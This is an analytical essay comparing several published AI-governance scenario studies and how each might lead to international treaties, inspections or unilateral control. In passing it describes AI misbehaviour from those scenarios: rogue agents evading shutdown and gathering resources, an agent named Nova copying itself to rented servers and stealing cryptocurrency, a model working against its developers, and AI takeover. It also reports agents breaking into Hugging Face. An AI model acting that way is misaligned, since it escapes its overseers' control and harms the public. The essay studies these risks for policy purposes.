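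*AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) describes five futures and scores each from 1 to 5 for global cooperation. At 1, rivalry over AI leads to conflict and disrupts supply chains. At 5, states still compete and build military AI but agree on shared standards, which is capable governance at best. The office set the ends of the scale at what it considers plausible for 2030, so it apparently doesn't expect a treaty with inspectors by then.

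*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios with two endings each. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) draws on a workshop in Ottawa with about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. It combines five speeds of progress, two degrees of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers into 30 possible futures, and develops five of them. Governance is not one of the variables and appears mostly as advice on what governments should do in each scenario.

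Barnett and Scher describe four main scenarios, including a worldwide halt and a US national project to build superintelligence. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a single scenario with two endings.

The table covers the main scenarios in which AI becomes transformative. Each is roughly rated low (L), moderate (M) or high (H) on binding obligation, the leading AI states, flow of information, verification and enforcement, in that order.

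| Scenario | Pace of AI | What might change governments' minds | In place at deployment | Five tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-Off (UK) | Beats experts at nearly all mental work from 2029 | A leaked warning, which leaders dismiss | Rival alliances | L L L L L | Misaligned AI controls critical systems |
| Transformation Economy (UK) | Can do most remote work from 2029 | Nothing | No shared rules | L L L L L | Mass unemployment, dependence on the US |
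| Take-off (Brussels) | Superintelligence on sale by early 2029 | A biological attack that kills a few people | Biosecurity rules | L L L L L | Abundance run by AI, or loss of control |
| Race ending (*AI 2027*) | Superintelligence around the end of 2027 | A leak about a misaligned model; leaders race on | None | L L L L L | Human extinction |
| Hypercompetition, Rogue ASI (Ottawa) | Superintelligence by 2030 | None described | None described | L L L L L | Danger of war or extinction |
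| Slowdown ending (*AI 2027*) | Superintelligence in 2028 | The same leak; leaders slow down | American oversight; a deal with China follows | L L L L L at first | A small American committee holds power |
| US National Project (MIRI) | Race to superintelligence | Fear of rivals | American controls, then a US-led regime | Set by the leader | American dominance, or disaster |
| Hyperpower (Ottawa) | Superintelligence by 2030 | None described | One controller | Set by the leader | Danger of global tyranny |
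| Augmented Growth (UK) | Can do most remote work by 2030 | Dangerous incidents | Safety standards among allies | M M M L L | Economic boom, mostly secure AI |
| Diplomacy, as of 2029 (Brussels) | AI speeds up AI research | An escaped AI, then a company's warning | US-China limits on releasing models | M H M M L | A treaty, or a pause that breaks down |
| Multipolar World (Brussels) | Military AI in use by 2028 | A nuclear standoff | Auditors, who arrive after deployment | M H M M M | Uneasy peace between three blocs |
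| Licensed Utopia, 2031 (Brussels) | Superhuman AI, held back from the public | Researchers learn to detect deception | Licences, audits and inspections | H H H H M | Fast growth, a few dominant companies |
| Halt (MIRI) | Stops before superintelligence | Persuasion or a warning shot | Monitored worldwide moratorium | H H H H H | Years or decades for safety research |

### The same scare, different outcomes

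AI causes or threatens serious harm in four of the UK office's five scenarios, but cooperation improves in only one of them. In Open Frontier, where progress slows after 2028, rogue agents gather resources, evade shutdown and cause outages, yet the scenario scores 2 for cooperation.

AI is equally capable in two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but cooperation scores 5 in the first and 1 in the second. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead allied governments to agree on safety standards. Serious misuse also continues in Transformation Economy, and the office doesn't explain why governments respond in one scenario and not the other. A possible reason is that two American companies hold nearly the whole market in Transformation Economy, which leaves other governments with little influence over AI.

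Özcan and colleagues' Diplomacy and Take-off differ even more sharply. In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly by phishing and stealing cryptocurrency. Nobody dies, but within weeks the American president asks companies to stop deploying new systems, and a summit in Washington soon produces an agreement to pool money for safety research.

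In Take-off, terrorists use an AI model without safeguards to help them make a virus, and several travellers die. Governments tighten control of biology laboratories and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings, but don't restrict AI development. By then businesses depend on AI and two countries have built superintelligent systems, so limiting AI would mean giving up far more than it would have two years earlier. This could partly explain why the response is weaker than in Diplomacy, but the two scenarios also start from different assumptions. Özcan and colleagues list "A crisis sparks international cooperation" among Diplomacy's starting assumptions, and start Take-off from the premise that the race overrides safety. The scenarios show what could follow from those assumptions, but they aren't evidence of which response is more likely.

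In *AI 2027*, the public learns that the leading American company's best model appears to be working against its developers. A small group of company and government officials then decides whether to carry on or slow down, and the rest of the scenario depends on their choice.

### How some scenarios reach inspections

*Diplomacy* passes through all three levels of governance. When Nova goes on sale in September 2027, an American institute has tested it, but no international body can restrict it. In February 2029 a company warns that its safeguards can no longer contain the risks of its newest model. It asks the United States and China to ban models above a certain level of ability, even for internal use.

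The two governments agree that their companies won't release more capable models to the public, and they ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. This is a sensible first bargain because each side can easily see what the other's companies release. But neither government agrees to stop research, and the deal doesn't cover secret military work.

The two endings diverge mainly because researchers in Licensed Utopia find a reliable way to detect when an AI is being deceptive, and use it to make much more powerful systems safe. The United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries then sign a treaty in late 2031. Companies need a licence to work on advanced models and must admit inspectors from the IAEA, which expands to take on the job. They also pay a 25 per cent tax, and treaty members share the revenue according to population and development needs. Members can raise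 the permitted level of capability each year by a supermajority vote.

In Unstable Pause, developers switch to systems that no longer reason in readable language, and safety research falls behind. The ban on releases makes this worse because foreign institutes can't study the newest models. In 2031 the United States starts a limited "pilot" of its best research agents, China starts its own within days, and both use the pilots to race.

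The treaty in Licensed Utopia therefore comes after researchers have made safety much easier to achieve, just as substitutes made it easier to give up ozone-depleting gases. It also comes more than two years after automation starts to show in national economies. Governance in this scenario would be capable at most when AI first transforms the economy.

In Multipolar World, China and the United States accept inspections without much trust or any progress on safety. China blockades Taiwan in 2028 and threatens nuclear action unless the United States stops its secret AI projects. Both governments back down, and auditors from other countries move into the main data centres and chip factories. The two powers give the auditors more authority after each new crisis. However, nobody has a complete register of chips, and a forbidden project could soon fit into a small hidden site as training becomes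 more efficient. The same rivalry leads to a war over Taiwan in the scenario's other ending, so a government could hardly choose this route.

Barnett and Scher describe several routes to a halt. Governments could agree on one directly. An American national project could lead to one after deciding that its own work was too dangerous. The monitoring that mutual threats of sabotage require could also develop into a formal agreement. If the United States had a large enough lead, it might pause alone at first and use the time to negotiate.

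The *AI 2027* team published its own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year.

In each route to strong governance, the United States and China both accept limits, and other countries join them or supply the auditors. Inspectors have something physical to check, usually chips or data centres, and governments gain time by restricting AI before the final rules are ready. Better safety research helps in Licensed Utopia, but a halt would be most useful if that research had failed.

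### Where the politics is assumed

In Multipolar World, leaders change course because each fears a nuclear war more than a pause. This is the clearest explanation of such a change, and most of the other scenarios offer little. In Augmented Growth, earlier incidents "mobilised" cooperation, but it isn't clear who gave way or what they received in return. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention a version of their Precarious Precipice scenario in which a coordinated global ban stops AI short of human-level general intelligence. They think this could be highly prosperous and less dangerous than an unplanned slowdown, but they don't describe the negotiations.

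Barnett and Scher call winning the support of key decision-makers the most difficult hurdle to preparing a halt, and they list how to win that support as a research question. They also note that a warning which convinces some people often has no effect on others.

### What has already happened

The scenarios in which AI progress slows look less plausible now than when they were published. In Özcan and colleagues' Plateau scenario, a shortage of good data and investment has flattened progress by late 2026, but METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent progress suggests the opposite. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their own stalled scenario highly unrealistic and use it to mark the lower limit.

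Real events have come close to testing the scenario in Diplomacy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face more than a year before Nova escapes in the scenario. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel that September, which resembles the scenario's hotline, but the American government did not ask companies to stop deploying AI. In the scenario, no major company calls for a pause in development until 2029, and the president responds by negotiating with China. In reality, the heads of several leading companies supported a slower pace in 2026, but neither government took up the idea.

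The record so far is evidence against expecting a near-miss to be enough to produce the response in Diplomacy. However, the Hugging Face break-in was arguably a milder shock than the one in the story, where Nova was on sale to the public and robbed ordinary people. OpenAI's agents were still under test. A more visible accident might still produce that response.

*AI 2027* also needs revising. In that scenario, one company, OpenBrain, dominates the American race. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges that several companies were competing for the lead by early 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. With competitors that close, one company would gain very little time by shutting down a dangerous model, so a slowdown would need industry-wide rules sooner.

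The UK office's scenarios are newer and have proved more accurate. Cooperation in December 2026 looks most like that in Slow Burn, which scores 3. In that scenario, competition continues and governments restrict trade in chips, but they avoid a severe breakdown. However, Slow Burn also assumes that AI progress is slow enough to limit the damage from weak institutions. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the same institutions would face something closer to the UK's Take-Off scenario, about two years earlier than the UK office envisaged.

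### Rules from a single leader

A country that gained a decisive lead in AI might not need other countries to agree to international rules. In Barnett and Scher's US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence, uses it to stop competing projects, and could force other countries into a regime it leads. That regime might have inspectors everywhere and severe penalties, so it could score highly on all five tests.

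If international governance means that states steer AI jointly, such a regime would still not qualify. The five tests measure how strong the rules are, not who makes them. Unequal power alone doesn't disqualify a regime, since the nuclear treaty also favours its most powerful members. Qualifying depends on whether the rules bind the leader too and whether the other members can change them. If inspectors could enter every data centre except the American ones, other countries would be under American control even if they had signed a treaty.

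The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows that the formal structure of international governance can be misleading. The United States combines its AI projects, and its superintelligence is loyal to a committee of company leaders and officials. China's AI is less capable and not loyal to China, so the United States can make a favourable deal with it. By about 2030 countries are joining a world government that carries the UN's name and is, on paper, the strongest international governance in any of these scenarios, but it is plainly under American control.

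In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, an AI called Consensus-1 rules the Earth and uses robotic police to enforce a treaty. States don't jointly govern AI in this scenario because they are under Consensus-1's rule.

Companies could also dictate terms to governments. In Özcan and colleagues' Silicon Blackmail, three American companies control about 85 per cent of the market for advanced AI. When the EU tries to tighten its data rules, they threaten to reduce their services or leave, and the EU gives way. They then use the same threat against American states. The companies mainly stop governments from making rules, rather than replacing international rules with their own.

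Cass-Beggs and da Mota include one version of Hyperpower that would count as international governance, in which several governments control a single superintelligence through an international organisation. They argue that ordinary checks and balances might fail if the person in charge of the AI also commanded the army. An organisation whose members included rival military powers would be harder to capture, because each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize the system. Even citizens of a stable democracy might be safer under that arrangement than if their own government controlled the system alone. But the members would have to trust each other enough to build the system together, and a member that expected to win alone would presumably have little reason to share it.

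Winning alone would be difficult. Barnett and Scher list seven ways for a national project to fail, including war, theft of the technology, loss of control and a seizure of power at home. If the project had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each one, and the risks were independent, it would avoid all seven only 48 per cent of the time. Superintelligence might also fail to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The November 2026 rule on renting American chips abroad is a small version of this unilateral approach, but it falls far short of dictating how China develops AI.

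### What scenario writing can show

Scenarios help planners find missing steps. A government that wants the treaty in Licensed Utopia can see that somebody must train inspectors and define a capability threshold well before 2031. The UK office recommends working backwards from a preferred future in this way and testing each policy against all five of its scenarios. A plan that relies on American goodwill, for example, would do badly in Transformation Economy.

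The number of scenarios that end in weak governance is not evidence of how likely that outcome is. The UK office did not estimate likelihoods and left out any action by the British government. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme futures that they thought officials had neglected. Adding detail to a scenario can also make it more convincing even though it becomes less likely.

*AI 2027* comes closest to a forecast. It says it was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. A note in the scenario says the slowdown ending was harder to write because it involved steering towards a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The race ending is therefore better evidence of what its writers expected in 2025, while the slowdown ending is closer to a plan.

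Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it seems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both *AI 2027* and Özcan and colleagues, and many people in this small field read the same forecasts. If several teams write that an accident leads to a deal between Washington and Beijing, they may have observed a real pattern in politics or picked up the plot from each other.
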